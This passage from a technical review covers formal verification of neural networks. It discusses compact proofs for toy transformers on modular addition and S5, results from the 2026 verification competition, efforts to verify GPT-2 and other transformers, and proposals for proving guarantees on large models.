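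They also compared networks using the same proof method. A single direction explains a network's attention table more accurately when the table is closer to rank one. For the method that limits the remainder by its singular value, the ratio of the first singular value to the second accounts for 41% of the variation in the bounds, and raising the ratio by 100 adds about two percentage points to the bound. At the other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, the ratio accounts for 22% to 42% of the variation. Some relationship is inevitable, since this method includes the second singular value directly in its error allowance. The result still supports the narrower claim that a more accurate explanation gives a better bound for the same amount of computation.

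Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, where a shorter description usually loses more detail, however good the method. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to consider both the proof's length and its bound. A proof that accuracy is at least 0%, for example, is as short as possible but requires no understanding.

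The evidence from the 102 proof strategies is narrower than it looks. One hundred of them come from combining ten ways of limiting the attention error, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice to use or omit the mean+diff trick. All 102 concern one task and one network design. They show that knowledge of these networks can shorten a proof, but they can't establish a general law about proofs and understanding.

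The other half of the claim, that proofs provide understanding, has less support. Replacing each row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changes the bound, which shows that the last token has little influence there. But the researchers could already see this from the table, and they concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

A proof could still be useful for judging explanations found in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two groups that gave incompatible but apparently valid explanations of the same network. They compare four approaches to explaining networks against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi wrote part of a proof for Gross and colleagues' paper, so this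 assessment of compact proofs is not fully independent. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also score explanations by faithfulness and complexity, but in a framework based on category theory.

A proof's bound is an imperfect score for an explanation because it also depends on the mathematician's skill. The limits of 43 and 2,732 on the attention error come from the same four matrices and the same explanation of what the network does. They differ only in the inequality used, yet only the limit of 43 is usable. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound may only mean that nobody has found the right inequality.

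## Compact proofs for networks with nonlinear layers

Gross and colleagues could replace each Max-of-K network with five tables because it has no MLP layer. This shortcut doesn't work for a network with an MLP layer, because the neurons apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

### Why a ReLU gets in the way

Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, because their matrices multiply into a single matrix. A stack of k linear layers, each with an m × m matrix, can therefore be described with only m² numbers. With ReLUs between the layers, the matrices no longer combine this way, so the description needs all km² numbers.

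A ReLU also makes it impossible to treat the inputs separately. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. A token's effect on a neuron's output depends on the other tokens, so a table with one entry per token can't describe the neuron.

The default method runs the layer on every input. This takes about n × d_mlp × d_model operations, where n is the number of inputs, d_mlp is the number of neurons and d_model is the length of the list of numbers each neuron receives. Yip and colleagues aimed for about d_mlp × d_model + n operations, roughly enough to read each weight once and list the inputs. Their networks have 3,481 inputs, 512 neurons and lists of 128 numbers, so the default takes about 228 million operations and their target is about 69,000.

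### Adding numbers on a circle

Yip and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Each network is a one-layer transformer that always gives both numbers an attention weight of ½, so the only nonlinear step is the MLP layer. They trained a main network and 150 others from different random starting weights, using 80% of the pairs. The networks trained for long enough to get every pair right.

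Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that such networks use an algorithm they called "pizza". It places the 59 numbers around several circles, like the hours on a clock. Each circle has its own frequency, which is the number of full turns made in counting through all 59 numbers. The main network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In the formulas below, k is the frequency multiplied by 2π/59, so ka is the angle of the number a.

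1. The network places a and b on the circle at angles ka and kb.
2. It takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.
3. It doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives k(a + b).
4. It gives each answer c a score that is higher the closer kc is to this angle.

The score of answer c from one circle is

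|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is a + b modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP layer performs the third step by running it on every input, but this didn't explain how a layer of ReLUs can double an angle.

### Rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues found that the network doubles the angle by adding up the outputs of many neurons, none of which doubles it alone. Each neuron works mostly with one circle. For most neurons in the main network, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the inputs and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights.

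Each neuron also has a phase φᵢ, an angle that determines which inputs activate it most. Write s for k(a + b)/2. Apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron on the circle, neuron i computes ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)), and its weight on answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The phase in the output is almost exactly twice the phase in the input. Together, the neurons on one circle compute

Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

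where wᵢ is a positive number that depends on the neuron's weights. Each term is the area of a rectangle with width wᵢ, and its height is the height of a curve at φᵢ. If the phases are spread around the whole circle, the rectangles approximate the area under that curve, which is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the cosine that the pizza algorithm needs.

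To derive the identity, let θ = s + φ and d = k(a + b − c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − d), which equals cos 2θ cos d + sin 2θ sin d. The sine term integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. The integral therefore equals cos d times the area under ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ. That area is ⅔ for all a, b and c.

### Bounding the error from the phases

A proof has to limit the difference between the rectangles and the true area. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first part is linear, so tables can describe it exactly. Only the second part needs the integral, and its curve is

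h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ)

The proof sorts the neurons by phase and lays the rectangles side by side around the circle. Because the slope of h is never steeper than 2, the curve differs from the height of rectangle i by at most 2|φ − φᵢ| at any angle φ within that rectangle. Adding up these limits bounds the total error. The calculation uses only the widths and phases, so it takes one pass through the neurons, and the bound holds for every a, b and c at once.

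A rectangle of width w with its phase in the middle adds at most w²/2 to the limit. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054, so there are about 116 neurons on that circle. If they were evenly spaced and had equal weights, the limit would be 116 × 0.054²/2, or about 0.17. The true area averages 0.85 in size, so the error would provably be at most 20% of a typical value.

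The real phases are less regular. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, close to what random placement would produce. The widths also don't match the gaps, so a rectangle can end up some distance from its own phase. Because h repeats every half-turn, the researchers could fold the circle in half, which made the rectangles narrower and recovered part of the loss. They also added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

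| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are below the 100% error that would result from predicting an area of zero every time, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded on one part of the circle and too sparse on the next, but Yip and colleagues did not find a quick way to take this into account. Their printed formula also swaps the cases for phases inside and outside their own rectangles. This is probably a misprint, since under the printed version a rectangle centred on its phase would add no error.

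In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output. Together, these 100 networks use 358 circles, and the rectangles approximate the area well for 295 of those circles. For these 295, the median upper bound on the rectangles' error is 47% of the typical area.

### What the rectangle proof leaves out

The limits cover only the largest part of the MLP layer's output. They omit the neurons' weaker frequencies, their biases and the path that bypasses the layer, so they don't give an accuracy bound for the network.

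The weaker frequencies matter. If a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score close to zero. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term favours the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest. The pizza formula alone accounts for 86% of the variation in the main network's scores, while cos(k(a + b − c)), without the distance factor, accounts for 98%.

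Running the network on all 3,481 pairs takes a fraction of a second and proves that every answer is right. The rectangle proof explains how the MLP layer works, but enumeration is the better way to get a guarantee for this network.

### Three explanations of the same networks

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to give a third and each can be undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements, x and y, means doing y first and then x, and the order usually matters.

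Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks to multiply in S5. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and learned from 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Two earlier groups had explained such networks in different ways:

- Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices.
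- Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron checks whether the product belongs to a particular set, such as all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3. Sets of this kind are called cosets. By combining many such checks, the network rules out the wrong answers.

This is the disagreement that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which includes parts of both.

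Their main example works with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which every rearrangement permutes among themselves. In simpler terms, the network stores one number for each of the five places and has a neuron for each pair of places (i, j), which makes 25 neurons. Suppose that y moves the object in place j to place q, and that x moves the object in place p to place i. The neuron computes

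ReLU(number for p − number for q)

and subtracts the result from the score of every answer that moves j to i. If the true product moves j to i, then p and q are the same place and the neuron subtracts nothing. The right answer therefore never loses any points. For a wrong answer, the five relevant differences add up to zero. If the stored numbers are all different, the differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points.

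For example, suppose the stored numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that x and y both leave everything in place. The answer "swap places 1 and 2" loses 2 − 1 = 1 point for moving 1 to 2, and nothing for moving 2 to 1. "Leave everything in place" loses nothing, so it scores highest. Any other x and y would produce the same set of penalties, but for different answers. So if a network follows this explanation exactly, running it on one pair shows how far the correct answer's score is above the next highest on all 14,400 pairs.

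Stander and colleagues observed that the neuron is zero for a whole coset of products, and its weights come from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. But the coset explanation doesn't determine the weights. Some weights that fit it would also make the neurons nearly zero for many other products, and a network with those weights would make mistakes. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices.

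The third explanation also accounts for the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional family of matrices for S5 much more often than another of the same size. The more common family needs only 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

### Using proofs to compare the explanations

Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation and their own into programs that compute accuracy bounds. Their own program takes a network's weights and a label for each neuron, which gives the neuron's role in the explanation. It then works as follows:

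1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs this network once to find M, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, it computes L, a limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose by departing from the idealised one.
4. It counts the pair as correct if M is larger than L.

As in the Max-of-K proofs, a misunderstanding can't produce a false proof. Wrong labels just make L large and the bound low.

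| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

Although the bound averages 50.4%, it is at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the weights and found that a different 45 networks don't fit their explanation. In some, the stored numbers differ from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the pairs (i, j) are missing. The bound averages 91.7% for the remaining 55 networks, which accounts for the entire 50.4% average. But the researchers found the 45 exceptions by investigating networks with poor bounds, so the 91.7% is not an independent test of the explanation.

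The measured speedup is smaller than the theoretical one. For a group of size |G| and m neurons, brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³, and the new program m|G|². For S5, these differ by a factor of 120, but the program was only three times as fast, because it still computes the neurons' values for every pair and avoids only scoring all 120 answers each time. The cubic proof for the Max-of-4 networks, however, needed only one check for about every 94 sequences. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time needed to label the neurons, which the usual definition of proof length leaves out. The labelling was automatic, but one step was unreliable, so the researchers ran the procedure several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound.

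A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also favoured a rival explanation, and supporters of the coset explanation might have found a better proof.

Wu and colleagues did show that the original evidence for the coset explanation was weak. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways, such as adding noise or reversing the sign of one input's weights, and the results matched their explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the explanation requires, yet each alteration changed performance in the same direction as in the original networks. Reversing the sign, for example, reduced accuracy to 0% in both cases. These tests therefore can't distinguish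 a network that uses cosets from one that doesn't.

The new explanation fits some groups better than others. Besides S5, Wu and colleagues tested S4 (the rearrangements of four objects) and A5 (the half of S5 that an even number of swaps can produce).

| Group | Elements | Pairs | Neurons | Networks that fit the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 24 | 576 | 64 | 52% |
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | 128 | 55% |
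| A5 | 60 | 3,600 | 256 | 22% |

Missing pairs are more common in groups that need many vectors relative to their size. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as the modular addition networks approximate an area with rectangles. They also tried to bound the networks' loss, which depends on confidence as well as correctness, but got no meaningful result.

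### When nobody knows the algorithm in advance

The researchers in these studies did not know beforehand what their networks had learned, and earlier work had missed both the rectangles and the 25-neuron circuit. But they knew the right answer to every input and could describe the tasks with well-developed mathematics. The tasks are also highly symmetric, so one calculation can cover many inputs. The domains are small enough for brute force, which gave the researchers the true accuracy or error to compare with each bound. Even with these advantages, nearly half of the S5 networks remained unexplained.

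Finding the explanations also took a lot of work. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be of practical use. They think their method could apply to other MLP layers whose neurons can be ordered so that neighbours behave alike, because an integral can then replace the sum. Wu and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons, but people had to discover what the labels should describe.

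*Interactions between crosscoder features* studies a story-writing model with 33 million parameters whose algorithm is unknown. The proof can treat all but the largest feature at each neuron as error because adding e to a ReLU's input changes its output by at most |e|. This method works for any MLP layer with ReLUs and requires no knowledge of the task, but it assumes that none of the errors cancel.

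The crosscoder's description of the model is also incomplete. With all its features, it recovers more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to the model's performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. A proof can't make up for what the description leaves out. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserves 63% of what the full description recovers if the crosscoder was trained to concentrate on one feature, and 10% otherwise. The method also lacks equally explicit error formulas for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

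Even a successful proof of this kind would cover less than the proofs about toy networks. It would concern the model's average loss on a fixed collection of stories, which brute force can compute by running the model on each story. The proof would guarantee nothing about other texts.

Another option is to change the network so that it is easier to prove things about. In a 2025 interview with Filan on the AXRP podcast, Gross said he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the small random-looking errors that make worst-case bounds loose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Gross and two others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. The resulting proof would apply only to the fine-tuned network, so anyone relying on it would have to use that network instead of the original and check that it still performs as well.

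## How complete verifiers fare on larger networks

Researchers can run a complete verifier without knowing what a network has learned, so they can use it on networks far too large for today's compact proofs. In 2026, one tool proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But those proofs cover at most 18 photographs and limited changes to them.

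### Three ways for a problem to grow

A verification problem gets harder if the network has more neurons or more inputs, or if the property covers a wider range of inputs. All three can increase the number of unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the range and off for others. The verifier may have to consider the on and off cases of an unstable neuron separately, so each one can double the number of cases. Stable neurons need no such split. If the range is so narrow that every neuron is stable, the network is linear throughout it, and one round of linear bound propagation gives an exact answer however many neurons there are.

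Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes, by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones. One way to do this uses the fact that a neuron that is always on outputs its own input z, and that for any constant c

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

If c lies inside z's range, both new neurons are unstable. Ladner and colleagues included 120 such problems, some with the original networks and some with altered ones, in the 2026 verification contest. The two best tools solved all of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 94.

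The contest runs every tool on the same sets of problems, using rented machines of equal cost, and allows at most about six hours for most sets. It scales the points in each set so that the best tool gets 100, which makes a set of 12 problems count as much as a set of 1,080.

The table shows seven of the 24 sets in the main part of the contest.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What each property covers | Settled by the best tool |
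|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 100% of 12 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole input square | 100% of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges around one setting | 95.2% of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 80.0% of 200 |
| Certifiably trained classifiers | Not reported | 3,072 or more | Small changes to one image | 63.3% of 60 |
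| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to chosen pixels of one image | 100% of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 61.5% of 200 |

No set of problems combines a large trained network, thousands of inputs and a property that covers the whole domain. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the people who proposed some of the sets removed the easy problems first.

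### Whole state spaces with few inputs

The safety certificates, a set called cersyve, come closest to exhaustive verification, meaning a claim about every possible input. Each certificate is a small network that marks the states of a controlled system as safe or unsafe. The property requires that every state marked safe satisfy the system's constraints, and that the controller never move the system from a state marked safe to one marked unsafe. If both requirements hold for every state, a system that starts in a state marked safe stays safe indefinitely, so a property about a single step is enough to establish the safety of the closed loop.

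Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck) settled all 12 problems within the limit of about 90 seconds each, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks come in pairs, one before and one after fine-tuning, so the six violations are probably in the earlier versions. Splitting was essential for the proofs, since SuperSimple, a basic tool that never splits, found all six counterexamples but proved nothing.

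A related set of problems, with six inputs, concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone that moves in two dimensions. Each property covers a ring-shaped region of states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, while no other tool proved any property, so a problem with few inputs can still be hard. α,β-CROWN clips away parts of the input range that can't contain a counterexample, and according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this cut the running time on problems of this type by more than half. The proofs are about a simplified drone, because the researchers replaced its equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them.

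The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem in the lattice set in under eight seconds. These networks were randomly generated, most of their weights are zero, and even the largest combines only 64 linear functions of two inputs.

Putting an image generator in front of the network also keeps the number of inputs low. One set of problems contains a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The attached generator draws each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier therefore searches four dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. Eight verifiers settled all 60 problems. These proofs cover every image that the generator draws from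 the permitted numbers, but a real camera image may not resemble any of them.

### Robustness of one image at a time

For networks with thousands of inputs, the contest problems are nearly all about local robustness. The CIFAR-100 set has two networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories, with 100 photographs for each network. Given 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 properties, found counterexamples to 33, and left 40 unsettled. The set excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify, so α,β-CROWN would probably settle a higher percentage of randomly selected images.

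VGG-16 is a much larger classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds for each of 15 properties and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The 15 proofs were most likely fast because few neurons are unstable when only a few pixels can change.

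Enumeration would also work for the narrowest properties of this kind. If only one colour value of one pixel can vary over all 256 levels, running the network on 256 images is enough to check the property for ordinary image files. The verifier's result is slightly stronger because it also covers fractional levels.

The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, yet they are harder to verify. Each property allows every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by up to one level (1/255). With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. These figures exclude ACT's unconfirmed verdicts of "holds" on all 200. The benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could easily certify, and its networks were simplified by replacing layer normalisation with batch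 normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

Attention is hard to bound partly because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, two linear upper limits on their product are

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1

At x = y = 0, both upper bounds equal 1, while the true product is 0. Restricting both variables to the range from 0 to 1 reduces the gap in the middle of the range to ¼, but no amount of splitting removes it entirely, because a product, like tanh, stays curved on any smaller range. A verifier that is complete for ReLU networks may therefore run forever on a transformer if the property holds with zero margin.

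Any weighted average of the two limits is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weights to suit the property, much as CROWN adjusts its slopes. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention.

The VGG-16 and vision transformer results hold only near the particular images tested, not for images in general. Changing each colour value by at most one level gives at most 3³⁰⁷² versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about one part in 10⁵⁹³² of all images of that size. The share of test images on which a network is found to be robust is a statistical estimate for new photographs, like ordinary test accuracy.

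Covering every image requires a property such as global robustness, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs. No classifier that gives more than one answer can satisfy it everywhere, because somewhere between two images with different answers, a tiny change switches the answer. A useful version therefore has to exempt inputs on which the network's confidence is low. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses this kind of property, which Katz and colleagues could prove only for networks smaller than the ACAS Xu ones.

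### Training networks to be easy to verify

Ordinary training minimises the errors a network makes on its training images. Certified training also uses bound propagation to compute the worst scores the network might give when an image changes slightly, and penalises the network if those scores would produce a wrong answer. This makes the bounds tighter, so the verifier has less to split.

The contest's certified-training set uses six classifiers trained this way. Before the contest, Kaulen, who proposed the set, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

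| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Right and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

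Networks trained to withstand input changes are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. The standard network trained for changes of 2/255 gets 83.54% right, and the one trained for 8/255 gets only 57.19%.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out. This figure understates the difficulty, because the networks misclassify about 23,300 of the images, and running a network once settles those. About 8% of the queries on correctly classified images timed out, and for the wide network trained for 2/255, the share was 17%. The timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

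The same network shows that extra neurons can make verification harder. It is more accurate than the standard version, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on at most 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier can't confirm this within the time limit.

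For the contest, Kaulen chose 60 of the 60,000 queries to cover a range of difficulty. Eighteen of them had timed out at 1,000 seconds, and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000. The best tool, again α,β-CROWN, settled 38 of the 60, or 63.3%, given about six minutes for each. Vibecheck settled 33 and NeuralSAT 20. These results are useful for comparing tools but are weak evidence of how often verification succeeds on these networks. The full set of 60,000 is better evidence of that.

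### Graphics processors and their memory

Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do well. The eight highest-placed tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with a GPU, although NNV, in fifth place, did most of its work on the CPU. The three tools whose teams chose a machine without a GPU came 9th, 11th and 12th. Two of those three, SuperSimple and SobolBox, are deliberately simple or can't prove anything, so hardware explains only part of the difference.

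Memory is the main limit. A linear bound on a neuron has one coefficient for each input. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 100,352 neurons and the image has 150,528 colour values, so a full table of coefficients would contain about 15 billion numbers. At four bytes per number, the table would need 60 GB, but the contest's graphics processors have 24 GB or less. Verifiers can avoid storing the whole table by processing the neurons in batches, but this takes longer.

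Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt two methods from the training of large models to verification. The standard software requires the weights and coefficients to fit on one graphics processor. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's calculations among several processors, and fully sharded data parallelism stores a slice of the data on each and collects the slices when a layer needs them. Both methods allow larger networks to fit in memory, but they do not tighten the bounds, so a search that needs billions of splits would still need that many.

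### Splitting the network into parts

Engineers have long verified large systems by proving properties of their parts separately. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest version of one such method, assume-guarantee reasoning. To prove that a system of two components has a property P, one chooses an assumption A about what passes between them, then proves that the first component has property P whenever A holds and that the second always makes A true.

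*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026) splits a single network into two components, which can be its earlier and later layers. A verifier proves that the earlier layers always produce values in some set A, then that the later layers give an acceptable output for everything in A, so it never has to hold the whole network in memory.

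Choosing A is difficult. For example, the absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, can be cut before the addition. If A only bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 1, the first part is easy to verify, but from A we can then prove only that y is at most 2. If A also bounds the sum of the two outputs by 1, the second part is trivial, but all the difficulty of the original problem moves to the first part. A good choice lies between these extremes, and is hard to find in a large network because there are thousands of values at each cut.

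The same method can connect a network to the rest of a system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from a safety property of the whole system. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets the specification, and a theorem prover (a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs) shows that any network meeting it makes the system safe. A language called Vehicle translates the specification for both tools, which reduces the risk that they work from slightly different versions of it. The network still has to be small enough for the verifier.

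### Language transformers

The developers of NeuralSAT have begun to work on language models, with a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen titled *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*. An abstract domain is a family of sets whose shape makes them easy to propagate through a network's layers. A common choice is the zonotope, which contains every point you can reach by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1.

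Zonotopes record dependence between values. If x lies between −1 and 1, a zonotope can represent x as α and −x as −α with the same α, so their sum is exactly 0, whereas separate intervals would only bound it between −2 and 2. But most nonlinear steps add new directions to cover their approximation errors, and in a deep transformer their number soon becomes unmanageable.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this growth by approximating all the layers up to a given point with a single linear function, calculated at the original input. They keep the most important directions and combine the others with the approximation error in one remainder. They applied this method to BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Most of the properties they checked concern attention, such as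 whether a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token.

In the smaller GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues tested two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated words. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the first head attended to the expected token in all 60 and the second in 36. They then allowed every number in the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) to change by up to 0.0005. Using only proved bounds, they certified that the first head's main target stays the same on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the second head on only one.

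Zhang and colleagues' results for several layers are weaker because they estimate the size of the remainder by sampling, then multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the worst case, so these are not proofs in the usual sense. They also derived a limit on the remainder that does not depend on sampling, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, which would make most certificates impossible.

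The method also becomes slow on the larger GPT-2, where it took about 45 minutes per input. It certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%. The inputs were apparently eight tokens long, since the method handled 8,192 directions and the model uses 1,024 numbers per token.

These properties cover an even narrower range than those for images. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. The region around a text therefore contains no other text, and a certificate for it covers one of the roughly 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of eight GPT-2 tokens. The certificate shows how sensitive the model's internal values are, but running the model once on that text gives as much information about what it does with real text.

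Ladner and Althoff use regions that do contain other texts. For each word, they take the smallest convex region that includes the embeddings of all its synonyms, so one calculation covers every combination of replacements. For now they need a separate region for each layer, but they hope to avoid this by bounding each attention and MLP layer in turn.

Even a better verifier could not prove a property that is false. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless, since many sentences have several reasonable continuations. A useful specification for a language model would therefore have to define which changes matter.

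The contest's sentence-classification problems test only a small network, not a language model. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has 128 hidden neurons, decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the speaker is a robot. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to 662. Each property covers a box of inputs around several paraphrases of one sentence, so a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

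### A verifier built in two months

Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak wrote mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second overall with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN and 2,679 for PyRAT. Vibecheck had no incorrect results. It took two months to build, while α,β-CROWN's methods come from a series of papers going back to 2018.

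So a competitive verifier now takes much less work to write than it used to, although the developers had unusual advantages. Bak had already written the verifier nnenum and had proposed several of the contest's problem sets. The earlier problems and results were public, so an AI coding tool had plenty of material for testing each change. Vibecheck also mostly combines published techniques, though its developers think its method of running branch and bound on graphics processors may be new.

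Cheaper programming has not made the hard problems much easier. Vibecheck settled 158 of the CIFAR-100 problems, two fewer than α,β-CROWN, and 178 of the 200 problems in a similar set based on TinyImageNet, one more than α,β-CROWN. Both tools left about a tenth or more of each set unsettled, and neither proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Vibecheck's result is evidence about the cost of implementing known methods, which still fail on many problems that concern only a single small image. AI tools may still find better algorithms.

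## Proposals for guarantees on large models

No current method can prove a useful property of a large language model for every possible input, and researchers disagree about whether any method ever will. Some propose replacing proofs with estimates, and others would prove properties of a small program that controls the model. Results from checking every short input might extend to longer ones, or AI might find proofs that people can't.

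### Does a short enough proof exist?

According to one argument, such guarantees are impossible because a superintelligent system could run any program. A proof of its safety would therefore have to cover arbitrary programs, and no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies that engineers successfully reason about particular programs every day. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

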